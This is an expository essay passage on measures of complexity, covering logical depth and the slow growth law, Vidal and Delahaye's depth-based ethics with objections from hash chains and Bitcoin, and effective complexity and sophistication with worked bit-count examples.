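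The timing is also a little awkward for a measure of complexity, because a high score here goes with a field of scattered debris, and not especially with the period in which moving patterns collide and build new ones. A random grid with half its cells alive is white noise under this encoding and scores close to zero. The final values in the table describe the state that remains after most of the activity has died down, and the distance to that state halved about every 1,100 generations. The measure does distinguish this outcome from that of badly overcrowded grids, which started with 80 percent of their cells alive and settled at much lower scores (0.173 with blocks of 32).

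### Window length and short records

Windows that are too short miss longer regularities, and windows that are too long leave too few observations of each pattern. Window length can also change a ranking. The repeated sequence 1, 2, 3 has the top score of 0.291 for windows of three, but it scores 0.165 for windows of six, about a third of the maximum for that length.

The number of possible patterns grows very fast with block size. Sigaki and colleagues used two-by-two pixel blocks because three-by-three blocks have 362,880 possible patterns, and a typical image in their collection had only about 800,000 pixels. The solar wind study uses the rule that a record should be more than ten times as long as the number of patterns. Astore and colleagues had 32,768 numbers for 720 patterns in their longest-block encoding, or about 46 per pattern, but they caution that having many more numbers than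 patterns doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate.

Short records make noise look structured, because chance leaves some patterns more common than others. The size of this error follows from a limit theorem by Silbernagel and Weiss. For white noise and windows of three values, the average complexity is about 0.94 divided by the number of windows. Thirty windows of white noise therefore have an average complexity of about 0.031, the same as an infinitely long random walk.

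Silbernagel and Weiss's main remedy is a formula for the joint sampling error of entropy and complexity, which lets a researcher draw a region of uncertainty around each point in the plane. An earlier method treated the patterns as independent draws, but theirs accounts for the dependence between them, including the dependence caused by overlapping windows. Series whose patterns are all equally likely need a separate formula because the usual approximation fails for them.

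## Logical depth: valuing long computations

Logical depth measures how long a computer needs to produce a single string from a short description. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced it in 1988, and other authors have since made it the basis of a system of ethics. A simple counter does badly on logical depth, although it scores at or near the top of several of the measures above, all of which apply to processes or distributions.

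### Why the shortest program is not enough

Any program that prints a string is a possible explanation of where the string came from. In Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), the shortest program is the most plausible explanation, because a longer one contains assumptions that the string doesn't require. The shortest program's running time is then an estimate of how many steps it took to produce the string.

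This estimate can be fragile. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while another program for the same string has 1,001 bits and runs for a thousand steps. The one-bit difference in length is the only evidence that the string has a long history. On a different general-purpose computer, the second program could be the shorter one, and the estimate would fall from a trillion steps to a thousand.

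Bennett therefore added a significance parameter s, which sets how many extra bits a program may have and still count. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, give the formula

depth of x at significance s = min { T(p) : p prints x and |p| − K(x) < s },

where T(p) is the running time of program p, |p| is its length and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The string in the example has a depth of a trillion steps at a significance of 1 bit, but only a thousand steps at 2 bits or more.

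Significance can be read as odds, because if coin tosses supplied the programs, each extra bit would halve the chance of getting a particular one. If a string has a depth of a trillion steps at a significance of 20 bits, any program that produces it faster is at least 20 bits longer than the shortest one, and so at least a million times less likely.

Bennett's preferred version compares each program with its own shortest description. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) describe the same idea as the shortest running time among programs that print the string and cannot be compressed by more than b bits. Both versions lead to the same conclusions about the examples below.

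### Zeros, coin flips and digits of π

A loop that prints a million zeros and a program that copies out a million coin flips each take about a million steps, hardly more than it takes to write the string down, so both strings are shallow.

The first million decimal digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to store, but much shorter programs can compute them. The following figures are rough estimates:

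| Program | Length (bits) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple digit-by-digit method | 1,500 | A trillion |
| Fast method, as used for record computations | 20,000 | A billion |
| Copying the stored digits | 3.3 million | A few million |

If no better programs exist, the digits have a depth of about a trillion steps at a significance of 1,000 bits, and about a billion at 100,000 bits. They are deeper than the zeros and the coin flips, but not dramatically, since an ordinary laptop can run the fast method in about a second. Nobody has proved that no program is both shorter and faster.

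### The slow growth law

Bennett proved in 1988 that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He called this the slow growth law.

To prove this, suppose a shallow string x has a fast, nearly incompressible program p, and a fast process with a short program turns x into y. Running p and then the process produces y quickly. The combined program is also nearly incompressible, because p can be read off from it, so a much shorter description of the combined program would give a much shorter description of p. Since y has a fast, nearly incompressible program, y is shallow too.

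If the process also tosses coins, the combined program has to include the results. Coin tosses rarely have a short description, and the chance that one exists halves with each bit it saves. A fast random process therefore has at most about a one in a million chance of producing depth at a significance level 20 bits higher.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett illustrates the slow growth law with a bottle of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics allows the nutrient to turn into bacteria, because the change lowers free energy. But the change is very unlikely, because it would create a great deal of complexity at once.

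Depth passes the repetition test from the first section because a program that prints one copy needs only a short addition to print many. Bennett notes that adding zeros or random digits also changes depth little, and that a noisy channel mostly lowers its significance. A small fragment can be as deep as the system it came from, just as a microscopic fossil can be evidence of a very long evolution.

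Depth also helps explain Carroll's puzzle of why closed systems become interesting and then dull. Bennett's example is a row of cells governed by a reversible rule, starting from a repeating pattern with one defect. At first the row gets deeper, because its state reflects how long it has been running. After an enormously long time, so little evidence of that history remains that a program could specify the state directly and print it quickly, so the row is shallow again.

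### How deep can a short program go?

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó studied how long a Turing machine, a simple model computer that reads and writes on a tape, can run before it stops. The busy beaver function gives the longest possible run for each number of internal states. For machines that use two symbols and start on a blank tape, the longest run is 6 steps with two states, 21 with three, 107 with four and 47,176,870 with five. With six states, the longest run exceeds a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below, although fewer than 60 bits can describe such a machine.

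No program can compute this function, or even an upper bound on it, for every number of states. If one could, people could find out whether any machine ever stops by running the machine for that long and checking whether it had stopped.

A long run doesn't guarantee a deep result. The five-state record holder leaves 4,098 ones on its tape in a regular pattern, which a short loop could print in far fewer steps. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it makes a computer run for a long time before stopping. Such an object can be shallow, because it specifies a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out.

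Some long runs, however, produce extremely deep results. Among the 1,000-bit programs that eventually stop, the longest-running takes T steps. A second program can use it as a timer to run every program shorter than 10,000 bits for T steps, then print the first 10,000-bit string that none of them has printed. Such a string must exist because there are more 10,000-bit strings than programs shorter than 10,000 bits.

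The second program is perhaps 2,000 bits long, but any program that prints the same string within T steps is at least 10,000 bits long. The string's depth therefore exceeds T at a significance of about 8,000 bits. Strings with very high effective complexity must also have enormous depth. Physical systems are more limited, and Bennett puts their maximum depth at an exponential function of their size, because they eventually return close to an earlier state.

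### Vidal and Delahaye's ethics

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose that organized complexity, which they define using logical depth, has value in itself. They want an ethics that any agent could adopt, including robots and extraterrestrials, and that could assign value to a symphony or a distant planet full of life.

The argument for logical depth starts from things people already value, such as living beings, works of art and scientific theories, which all took a long time to develop. On this argument, Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of that value because it is highest for random strings. Energy use is also a poor measure, since making an aluminum ingot takes a lot of energy without making the ingot complex. Logical depth favors short explanations, as science does, and increases with the computation needed to rebuild an object from such an explanation.

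They derive three imperatives from this:

- **Preserve** organized complexity, for example by protecting endangered species and backing up data.
- **Augment** it by creating new works, theories and structures.
- **Recursively promote** whatever preserves and augments it. Writing a book about a new theorem protects the theorem, founding a library protects the book, and supporting a government that pays for libraries protects the library.

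The slow growth law supports the imperative to preserve, because nobody can quickly replace something that took a long computation to produce. Vidal and Delahaye go too far when they suggest that the law could have refuted spontaneous generation without any experiment. Spontaneous generation was the old belief that life arises in broth within days. Experimenters often made their broths from meat or plants, which left the remains of organisms in them. Bennett thinks even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history, so such a broth may already have been deep.

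One of their examples of a deep string, the sequence of prime numbers, is also a little awkward. They later use tables of primes as an example of data that people can now delete, because modern algorithms regenerate them so quickly.

#### Copies and destruction

Vidal and Delahaye consider destroying one of a hundred copies of a book much less serious than destroying the last one, because by the definition of logical depth, two identical books together are about as deep as one. But adding up depth across separate places or persons can change this conclusion. Vidal and Delahaye list five possible goals and do not choose between them.

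Suppose one library has a depth of 100 in some unit and another has a depth of 1, and someone fills the second with copies of everything in the first:

| Goal | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of everything taken together | About 100 | About 100 |
| Sum of the depths | 101 | 200 |
| Depth of the shallowest library | 1 | 100 |
| Depth of the deepest library | 100 | 100 |
| Product of the depths | 100 | 10,000 |

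Three of the five goals reward copying, even though depth itself does not. The other two avoid this but can let one very deep object outweigh everything else. Bennett considers it an advantage that depth has no fixed limit relative to an object's size, but in an ethics that values depth, this means one small object could matter more than a whole library.

Copies can also have indirect value, since they let many people use a book to create something new. Vidal and Delahaye therefore think it may sometimes be best to destroy nothing, even if some of the data has no immediate use.

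#### People

The system depends heavily on further assumptions when applied to people. Vidal and Delahaye admit that a strict application would seem to value a genius above an average person. They support equal rights instead, because this seems most compatible with democracy and an efficient society. They also write that totalitarian societies would be preferable if they were better at preserving and creating complexity, though they believe democracies do better. Equal treatment therefore depends on an empirical claim about what produces the most complexity, a weaker guarantee than most defenders of human rights would accept.

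### Zenil's case for an uncomputable ethics

No program can compute logical depth in general. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, argues that this can be an advantage for an ethics, because a goal that nobody can fully calculate has no final state to reach and so leaves many directions open. But people also need answers to immediate questions, so Zenil wants a framework that is undecidable at the largest scale but decidable locally, where people can simulate the consequences of an action, for instance by estimating how much unnecessary suffering it would cause.

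Zenil doesn't think that maximizing depth meets the local requirement. For example, it doesn't settle whether to have children. A new person may create depth, but two people don't automatically create twice as much, and a growing population could exhaust the resources needed to create it. Even killing a neighbor might raise or lower the total. Defenders can answer almost any counterexample by saying that depth will increase in some way nobody can foresee. Zenil compares this to religious appeals to an unseen plan.

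Zenil also suggests that if depth were the only goal, people would have to devote all their resources to computing K₀, Bennett's name for a table that lists whether each program ever stops. Roughly the first million entries of this table contain the same information as 20 bits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a random program stops. Ω is shallow because it is random, while K₀ is deep because working out its entries from those bits takes so much computing. Zenil adds that people might become irrelevant to the goal if machines became better than them at this work.

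These criticisms are stronger than his case for uncomputability. A goal such as making an ever longer list of primes is open-ended but still computable. Uncomputability also doesn't stop anyone from pursuing depth, because someone who can't measure depth may still know an easy way to increase it.

### A trillion hashes

A hash function scrambles an input into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. Suppose a program starts with 256 zeros, applies SHA-256 a trillion times in a row, and prints every billionth result. It prints 1,000 values, or 256,000 bits.

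The program is only a few thousand bits long, say 5,000. An ordinary processor could finish the run in about a day. Each hash takes a few thousand elementary steps, so the whole run takes several quadrillion. That is more than a million times as many as the fast method takes to compute a million digits of π.

A faster program can store some of the 1,000 values. Each stored value costs 256 bits and saves a billion hashes, because the program can print it and continue from there:

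| Stored values | Extra length (bits) | Hashes left to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 2,560 | 990 billion |
| 100 | 25,600 | 900 billion |
| 500 | 128,000 | 500 billion |
| 1,000 | About 251,000 | 0 |

At a significance of 25,600 bits, the depth is still about 900 billion hashes. It would fall faster if depth meant waiting time on a parallel computer. Nine evenly spaced stored values would let ten processors work at once and cut the wait to a tenth.

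A single value at the end of the chain would not be deep, even though finding it takes the same trillion hashes. A program that stores its 256 bits and prints them immediately is far shorter than one that includes SHA-256. The output needs at least 20 values before a program that computes them is shorter than one that lists them, and each further value adds 256 bits of significance.

All of this assumes that the chain has no shortcut. Nobody knows of one, and the values are very unlikely to repeat within a trillion steps, but nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible. Computer scientists don't know whether every problem that needs little memory can also be solved quickly (the P = PSPACE question). Bennett notes that until they settle this, nobody can point to a system that provably creates more depth than some polynomial function of the memory it uses. But he argues that if strong cryptographic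 functions exist, machines with little memory can produce deep objects efficiently.

If there is no shortcut, the chain is a serious problem for an ethics in which people should increase depth. Its 1,000 values look like coin flips and have no use. Replacing the trillion with a quadrillion adds only a few bits to the program and makes the result a thousand times deeper. The slow growth law guarantees that the long computation has to be done, but not that it is useful.

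### Is the Bitcoin blockchain deep?

Vidal and Delahaye claim that the blockchain, the public record of all Bitcoin payments, has great logical depth. They say this depth makes the record nearly impossible to falsify, and they present the blockchain as a practical link between depth and intrinsic value.

To add a block of payments to the chain, a Bitcoin miner has to find a number, called a nonce, that makes the block's hash fall below a set limit. The only known method is trial and error, which has recently taken around 2⁷⁹ tries per block. But once someone has found a nonce, any program can simply print it. The nonce has 32 bits, but miners also vary other parts of the block, so recording the successful try takes about 79 bits.

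A single block is therefore not deep. The code to repeat the search would take thousands of bits and save only 79. Even if the code took no bits, the significance could not exceed about 79 bits.

The claim is stronger for the whole chain, because a program needs only one copy of the search code for more than 900,000 blocks. Searching saves fewer bits for earlier blocks, which were easier to find, but a program that stores all the successful tries is still roughly 60 million bits longer than the shortest one. Below that significance, a program has to do at least some of the searching, although storing ten bits per block (about ten million in total) makes the search about a thousand times shorter. The blockchain is therefore very deep at a significance of a few thousand bits, as long as SHA-256 has no shortcut.

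Almost none of this depth comes from the payments. A chain of equally difficult blocks without payments would be almost as deep. The work makes the record hard to forge, which is useful to people who rely on it, but that is a reason to value the work as a means and not for its own sake. Zenil uses Bitcoin to argue the other side, saying that mining raises the world's depth while wasting electricity and bringing no evident benefit.

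### Possible replies

Vidal and Delahaye say that depth is a suitable definition of organized complexity "at least in a first approximation". This can be good enough to explain why people preserve old books and rare species, since most deep things people encounter are products of evolution or careful work. It is less reliable as an instruction to increase depth, because someone who follows it will look for the easiest way to do so, and hash chains are much easier to produce than symphonies.

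Another reply is that depth is evidence that work was done, but not that the work was valuable. This fits Bennett's description of a deep object as one with internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history. The hash chain has such a history, so on this reading it is correct to call the chain deep. But the ethics then needs a separate reason to value the work. Vidal and Delahaye seem to rely on one when they say that the effort that counts in science must be "well-formed and well-informed". The definition of depth does not distinguish such effort from hashing.

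Depth could also be one condition among several. Vidal and Delahaye insist that their three imperatives work together, and the imperative to promote future complexity counts against using scarce electricity to compute hashes. This is the best reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If depth also measures future complexity, it might be best to save the electricity for a longer hash chain later.

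Bennett's notion of a "wise" object could help here. An object is wise if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects easy to compute. The hash chain would probably not qualify, because knowing its values helps only in computing other parts of the same chain. But someone would still have to decide which families are interesting, and Bennett gives the table K₀ as an example of a wise object.

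### What the proponents concede

Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that people can rarely prove an object's exact depth. Bennett adds that it is possible, with enormous effort, to prove that a string is deep by finding a short program for it and checking that no fast program is nearly as short. Proving that a string is shallow is harder because it would require ruling out every shorter program, including ones that may run forever.

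Vidal and Delahaye hope that approximations will help, as they have for Kolmogorov complexity. Zenil and colleagues estimate the depth of short strings by running a huge number of five-state Turing machines and recording how long the smallest machine takes to print each string. They applied the method to the behavior of ants, fruit flies and rats. Their related method for estimating the Kolmogorov complexity of longer strings adds up the values of short pieces. The pieces of a hash chain look random, so no such method is likely to detect the computation behind them.

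It is also unclear where an object's history begins. Vidal and Delahaye ask whether the computation behind a human being starts at birth, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe, but don't answer. They say that their principles don't give simple solutions in practice, and that other definitions of complexity could support somewhat different ethical systems. They usually respond that other theories have the same difficulties. An ethics based on happiness, for example, also has to choose whether to prioritize total happiness, average happiness or the happiness of the worst off.

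That defense is fair for the problems of measurement and distribution, but it doesn't help with pointless computation, which is a problem only for depth. Their replies to objections discuss murderers, dictatorships and the price of minimalist art, but not useless deep objects.

Vidal later became more skeptical about maximizing any single measure. Vidal and Delahaye had suggested that the growth of organized complexity could replace happiness as the quantity that utilitarians maximize. In *Ethics and Complexity*, Vidal and Heylighen object that such theories assume a clear and unchanging measure of benefit, although a goal can become irrelevant while people are still pursuing it. They cite the earlier proposal as one of several attempts at a universal ethics and don't withdraw it. They plan next to look for virtues that could apply to any agent, including organizations and machines.

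## Effective complexity: separating regularities from random detail

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity in 1996. It counts only the bits that describe an object's regularities and ignores running time. The chain of a trillion hashes is extremely deep, but its effective complexity is at most about 5,000 bits, the length of the program that prints it.

### Describing the rules and leaving out the rest

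Gell-Mann and Lloyd represent an object as a string of bits and look for an ensemble that could have produced it. An ensemble is a probability distribution over strings, such as the one for a million flips of a fair coin. The description of the ensemble covers the string's regularities, and the extra information needed to identify the string is random detail.

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, compare this to a scientist's search for a theory that explains one set of data. A good theory is short, but it also favors some outcomes over others, because a theory that allows every outcome would not explain the data. A good ensemble therefore keeps two quantities small. The first is its description length K, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The second is its entropy H, roughly the number of bits needed to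 pick out one of its strings. Gell-Mann and Lloyd call K + H the total information.

They then find the effective complexity of a string in three steps:

1. Keep only the ensembles for which the string is typical, meaning that its probability is not much lower than that of an ordinary outcome.
2. Among those, keep the ensembles whose total information is close to the lowest possible.
3. Choose the remaining ensemble with the shortest description. The length of that description is the effective complexity.

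The lowest possible total is roughly the string's own Kolmogorov complexity. An ensemble containing only this string reaches it, because its entropy is zero and describing it amounts to describing the string. No ensemble can do much better, because a program could print the string by computing the ensemble and then picking the string out, and that program can't be shorter than the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

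### Zeros, fair flips and biased flips

The table applies these steps to three strings of a million bits each: all zeros, flips of a fair coin, and flips of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. It assumes that exactly 700,000 of the biased flips were heads, and that a simple ensemble takes about 100 bits to describe.

| String | Ensemble | Description (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Total (bits) |
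|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | This string only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Zeros | All million-bit strings | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Fair flips | This string only | 1,000,100 | 0 | 1,000,100 |
| Fair flips | All million-bit strings | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Biased flips | This string only | 881,400 | 0 | 881,400 |
| Biased flips | All million-bit strings | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Biased flips | Independent flips, 70 percent heads | 110 | 881,290 | 881,400 |

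For the zeros, the total for the ensemble of all million-bit strings is about 10,000 times too high, so only the one-member ensemble qualifies, and the score is 100 bits. For the fair flips, both ensembles have the same total, so the one with the shorter description determines the score, which is again 100 bits.

For the biased flips, the ensemble of all strings is 118,700 bits above the minimum, so the description has to include the bias. That takes perhaps 10 more bits, which brings the score to 110. A less round count, such as 718,281 heads, would add as many as 20 bits.

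The three strings have very different Kolmogorov complexities but almost the same effective complexity. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, in *The problem of Sophistication*, make a similar comparison with television noise. Making more of the pixels black makes the noise easier to compress but no more interesting to watch. Similarly, the coin that lands heads 11 percent of the time maximizes the simple product h(1 − h), but its effective complexity is only about 110 bits.

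Copying also adds very little. Two identical books need only one description of their regularities, plus an instruction to print the text twice.

### The formal definition

For a string x, Ay and colleagues require an ensemble E to meet two conditions:

E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ))

K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the ensembles that meet both conditions. The user chooses δ and Δ. The program for E must also compute E's entropy, because some computable ensembles have an entropy that no program can compute.

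The first condition defines "typical". For the biased coin, a string with exactly 700,000 heads has a probability of 2^(−881,291), and the exponent matches the entropy. With δ = 0.01, strings with at least about 692,800 heads count as typical. The condition sets no upper limit on the number of heads, so a string of a million heads, the most likely single outcome, also counts as typical. The second condition rules out the biased coin for that string because the coin's entropy is far too high.

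Without the first condition, a process that almost always prints zeros could count as a good explanation of a million coin flips. Suppose a process prints a million zeros, except that one time in a million it prints a million fair coin flips. This process is easy to describe and has an entropy of only about 1 bit. It could produce any given record of flips, but with a probability of 2^(−1,000,000) divided by a million, which is far too low for the record to be typical.

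The tolerance Δ determines how many bits a regularity must save before it counts. If Δ were above 118,700 bits in the example, the ensemble of all strings would be acceptable for the biased flips too, and their bias would count as noise. A large enough Δ makes every string simple. If Δ is too small, there may be no ensemble that qualifies, and the effective complexity is then infinite by definition.

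A user can also restrict which ensembles are allowed. Ay and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. The user may want the theory to account for a property they consider important, such as a physicist who wants a theory of the universe to explain why the fine-structure constant is about 1/137. Or the user may have further information about the source, such as the temperature of a gas whose molecules they have measured. Constraints remove candidate ensembles, so they cannot lower the effective complexity.

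### Why random strings score low

Ay and colleagues prove that every incompressible string has a low effective complexity. They call a string of n bits r-incompressible if

K(x) ≥ n + K(n) − r,

where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. At most about one string in 2^r fails this test, up to a constant factor.

The proof uses the ensemble of all n-bit strings with equal probabilities. Its entropy is n bits, and its description only has to specify n, which takes K(n) bits plus a constant c. The total, n + K(n) + c, exceeds K(x) by at most r + c bits. If the tolerance Δ is at least r + c, this ensemble qualifies, and the effective complexity is at most K(n) + c, or about log₂ n bits plus smaller terms. For a million-bit string, log₂ n is about 20, and the rest of the 100 bits in the table is overhead.

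Ay and colleagues also show that some strings have an effective complexity close to their length, but their proof gives no practical way to construct them.

### Do more ordered strings score higher?

Wiesner and Ladyman say that effective complexity, like statistical complexity, increases steadily with order. They argue that replacing some of a string's regular bits with random ones removes regularities and so lowers its effective complexity.

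The string of zeros is a counterexample. It is as ordered as a string can be and scores about 100 bits. Replacing every second zero with a coin flip makes it less ordered, but the description must also specify which positions are fixed, so the score rises to perhaps 120 bits. Replacing the remaining zeros with coin flips brings the score back to about 100.

More generally, K(E) can't exceed K(x) + Δ, so a string with a very short program can't have a high effective complexity. Incompressible strings can't either, by the proof above. High scores are possible only between these extremes, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd claimed. Wiesner and Ladyman's argument applies to strings whose regularities already take a long description, since randomizing part of such a string can remove some of them. Effective complexity measures the length of the rules, so a perfectly ordered string scores low if a very short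 rule produces it.

### Sophistication and the structure function

The idea of splitting a description this way is older than effective complexity. In *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) trace it to Kolmogorov, who represented a string's regularities by a finite set of strings. Koppel later used computable functions instead and called the resulting measure sophistication. Antunes and Fortnow, and independently Li and Vitányi, simplified his definition for finite strings.

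Antunes and Fortnow's version uses a two-part code, which consists of a program p for the regularities and data d for the details. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets three requirements:

- p produces an output for every possible input.
- With the right input d, p prints x.
- The combined length of p and d is at most c bits more than the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

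Because p must always produce an output, it can't be a general-purpose computer that runs whatever program it receives, since some programs never stop. If p could be such a computer, d could be the shortest program for x, and every string would have the same very low sophistication.

Kolmogorov's structure function shows how the split changes with the length of the model's description. Its value at i is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the smallest set of strings that contains x and can be described in at most i bits. This is the number of bits needed to pick x out of that set.

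Suppose every second symbol of a million-bit string is 1, and exactly 350,000 of the other 500,000 symbols are 1 in no particular order. With rough figures for the length of each description, the best models are:

| Set of strings | Model (bits) | Remaining detail (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million-bit strings | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Those with 850,000 ones | 120 | 609,830 | 609,950 |
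| Those with 1 in every second position and 350,000 other ones | 150 | 440,640 | 440,790 |
| The same, with 200,000 bits of the detail fixed in advance | 200,150 | 240,640 | 440,790 |
| This string only | 440,790 | 0 | 440,790 |

The first 50 bits added to the model shorten the detail by more than half a million bits. After that, each bit added shortens the detail by only one bit, because the added bits only record the results of coin flips. The split between model and detail falls where this one-for-one exchange begins, so the sophistication is about 150 bits. If the tolerance were above 169,160 bits, the 120-bit model would qualify, and the rule about every second symbol would count as detail.

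Effective complexity and sophistication usually separate regularities from random detail at almost the same point. According to Antunes and colleagues, the two measures agree to within a margin proportional to the logarithm of the string's length, if the tolerance can shift by a similar amount.

### Several patterns in one record

Wiesner and Ladyman call effective complexity impractical, because telling someone to find the ensemble of a rain forest, for example, leaves too much unspecified. They cite the philosopher James McAllister, who argued in *Effective complexity as a measure of information content* (2003) that one data set contains several patterns, each of which could be called its regularity. His examples include weather records and microwave maps of the sky. A temperature record contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and slow changes in climate. A microwave map combines radiation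 from the early universe with emission from our own galaxy, and astronomers who study one may have to remove the other.

The total information answers part of this objection. Suppose a record contains ten years of hourly temperatures, and ignoring the yearly cycle doubles the spread of the unexplained variation. Each of the 87,600 readings then takes about one more bit to record, while describing the cycle's size and timing takes perhaps 100 bits. Unless the tolerance is enormous, a qualifying ensemble has to include the yearly cycle and, for the same reason, the daily one. A researcher who cares about only one of them therefore can't treat the other as noise.

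But people still decide what to record, how finely to measure it and how large to make the tolerance. For example, a record of daily averages has no daily cycle to describe. Gell-Mann and Lloyd accept this dependence and, according to Wiesner and Ladyman, consider the measure subjective.

### A book's vocabulary can count as noise

The split can also leave out structure that most people would want to count. Suppose, for illustration, that a book contains a million bits of English prose, that spelling out its vocabulary takes 80,000 bits, and that choosing the words of the text from that vocabulary takes another 180,000. A model that includes the vocabulary is then perhaps 80,300 bits long and leaves 180,000 bits of detail.

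Another model specifies that the text uses some list of words, without giving the list. This model takes perhaps 400 bits, but the detail grows to 260,000 bits because it now includes the vocabulary. The total is 260,400 bits, compared with 260,300 for the previous model. With a tolerance of at least 100 bits, both models qualify, and we use the shorter one, so the book's effective complexity is at most 400 bits.

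This happens because the spellings of words are largely arbitrary. No short rule generates the list of spellings, so it takes the same number of bits in either part of the description, and the definition counts it as detail whenever possible. Similarly, when a random block of 1,000 bits repeats a thousand times, only the repetition counts as regular, not the contents of the block.

Bloem and colleagues describe a model that does this for nearly every string. It is a general-purpose computer with a time limit given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that only extremely long computations exceed the limit. The limit ensures that the model always produces an output, a requirement that ruled out ordinary general-purpose computers. The model's size is fixed, and its input can be the shortest program for almost any normal string. If this model qualifies, a film's dialogue and plot twists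 add nothing to its sophistication.

Antunes and colleagues' main theorem supports the same conclusion. They convert logical depth from a number of steps into the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long, and prove that the result is close to sophistication. Even a trillion steps converts to a small number of bits, because a very short program can count to a trillion. A string therefore has low sophistication if a nearly shortest program for it can produce it with an ordinary amount of computing.

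### How the choice of computer changes the score

Bloem and colleagues argue that sophistication, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, can change by far more than a constant when defined using a different general-purpose computer.

Their simplest example is a computer that selects model number i when its input begins with 2^i zeros. This computer is still general-purpose, and Kolmogorov complexity stays the same up to a constant because a program can first load a more efficient computer. But selecting a model that normally takes 400 bits would require more zeros than the observable universe could store. Effective complexity avoids this problem because it measures a model by the length of its shortest description.

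A smaller remaining problem is that some computers need a fixed number of extra bits to describe any model that contains more than one string. Suppose this penalty is 1,000 bits and the tolerance is 500. The ensemble of all million-bit strings then no longer qualifies as a model of the fair coin flips, and only the ensemble containing just the observed string is left. The score jumps from 100 bits to about a million, the entire Kolmogorov complexity of the string. In *Two Problems for Sophistication* (2015), Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans conclude that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively.

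A user can avoid this jump by choosing the tolerance after choosing the computer. A tolerance of more than 1,000 bits would give the coin flips a low score again, and Ay and colleagues' theorem likewise requires the tolerance to exceed a constant that depends on the computer. But no single tolerance is large enough for every computer, and a larger tolerance discards regularities that save only a few hundred bits. It also makes vocabulary more likely to count as noise.

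### Other model classes and selection rules

Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, argues that the method is robust because three approaches give essentially the same sophistication: looking for the shortest two-part description, the smallest set that contains the string, or the set in which the string is most typical. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* adds that its results for finite sets also hold for computable probability distributions and for functions that always produce an output.

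These equivalences hold only within logarithmic margins in both the score and the tolerance. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some strings, raising the tolerance from c by an amount proportional to log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. Two definitions can therefore be equivalent under these theorems and still give very different numbers at the same tolerance.

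Antunes and colleagues conclude that sophistication is a function of the tolerance, not a single number, and Bédard also treats it as a curve. The curve is useful for studying one string because it shows whether the split between regularities and random detail is stable as the tolerance changes. But it doesn't rank two strings if their curves cross.

Restricting the models can keep the vocabulary from being counted as random detail. Statisticians often consider only coins with a fixed bias, or Markov chains with a certain number of states. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* notes that these classes are poorer than the class of all computable distributions, which includes models of moderate complexity that imitate a general-purpose computer. A Markov chain for English has to include its own table of probabilities, so spelling patterns remain in the model. But regularities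 outside the chosen class look like noise. For example, the digits of π would probably seem random to someone who considers only Markov chains.

### Fixing the constraints in advance

Constraints on the ensemble can also make the vocabulary count toward effective complexity again. If every string in the ensemble must consist of words from a certain dictionary, the description of the ensemble has to contain most of the information in that dictionary. The book in the example would then score around 80,000 bits again.

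But a constraint can raise the effective complexity of any string. Someone could look at a million coin flips and declare the first 500,000 important. Every string in a permitted ensemble would then have to begin with those flips, and the effective complexity would be at least about 500,000 bits. Ay and colleagues allow the constraints to depend on the string, so their definition doesn't exclude this.

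The remedy is to choose the constraints before seeing the string and to keep them short. Ay and colleagues proved that if a constraint is a simple pass/fail test, an incompressible string that passes has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n bits plus the length of the constraint's description. The tolerance must also grow by that length. Sequences of coin flips therefore still have low effective complexity when the constraints are simple.

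Even then, the score depends heavily on who writes the constraints. An 80,000-bit dictionary accounts for nearly all of the book's score, and any other text using the same words would score about the same. A string that breaks the rule about words has no permitted ensemble, so its effective complexity is infinite. Anyone who ranks strings under a fixed constraint has to exclude such strings first, or random letters will score higher than any book.

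## Which strings have the highest sophistication

Ay and colleagues proved that at every length, some strings have an effective complexity close to that length. With δ = 0, the effective complexity of an n-bit string can reach about n − log₂ n, minus smaller terms and a few multiples of the tolerance. The proof uses a lemma about finite sets from *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Péter Gács, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi. Effective complexity and sophistication agree closely enough that finite sets can serve as models for both.

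### A string that only long models fit

The construction works by elimination. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) give a general version in *Algorithmic statistics*, and the following example applies it to strings of a million bits.

For every i below 990,000, we look at each set of strings whose shortest complete description has i bits. If the set has at most 2^(999,979 − i) members, we cross out all its members. There are at most 2^i such sets, so each value of i removes at most 2^999,979 strings. Since i takes fewer than 2^20 values, more than half of all million-bit strings remain. The string we want is the first of these in alphabetical order.

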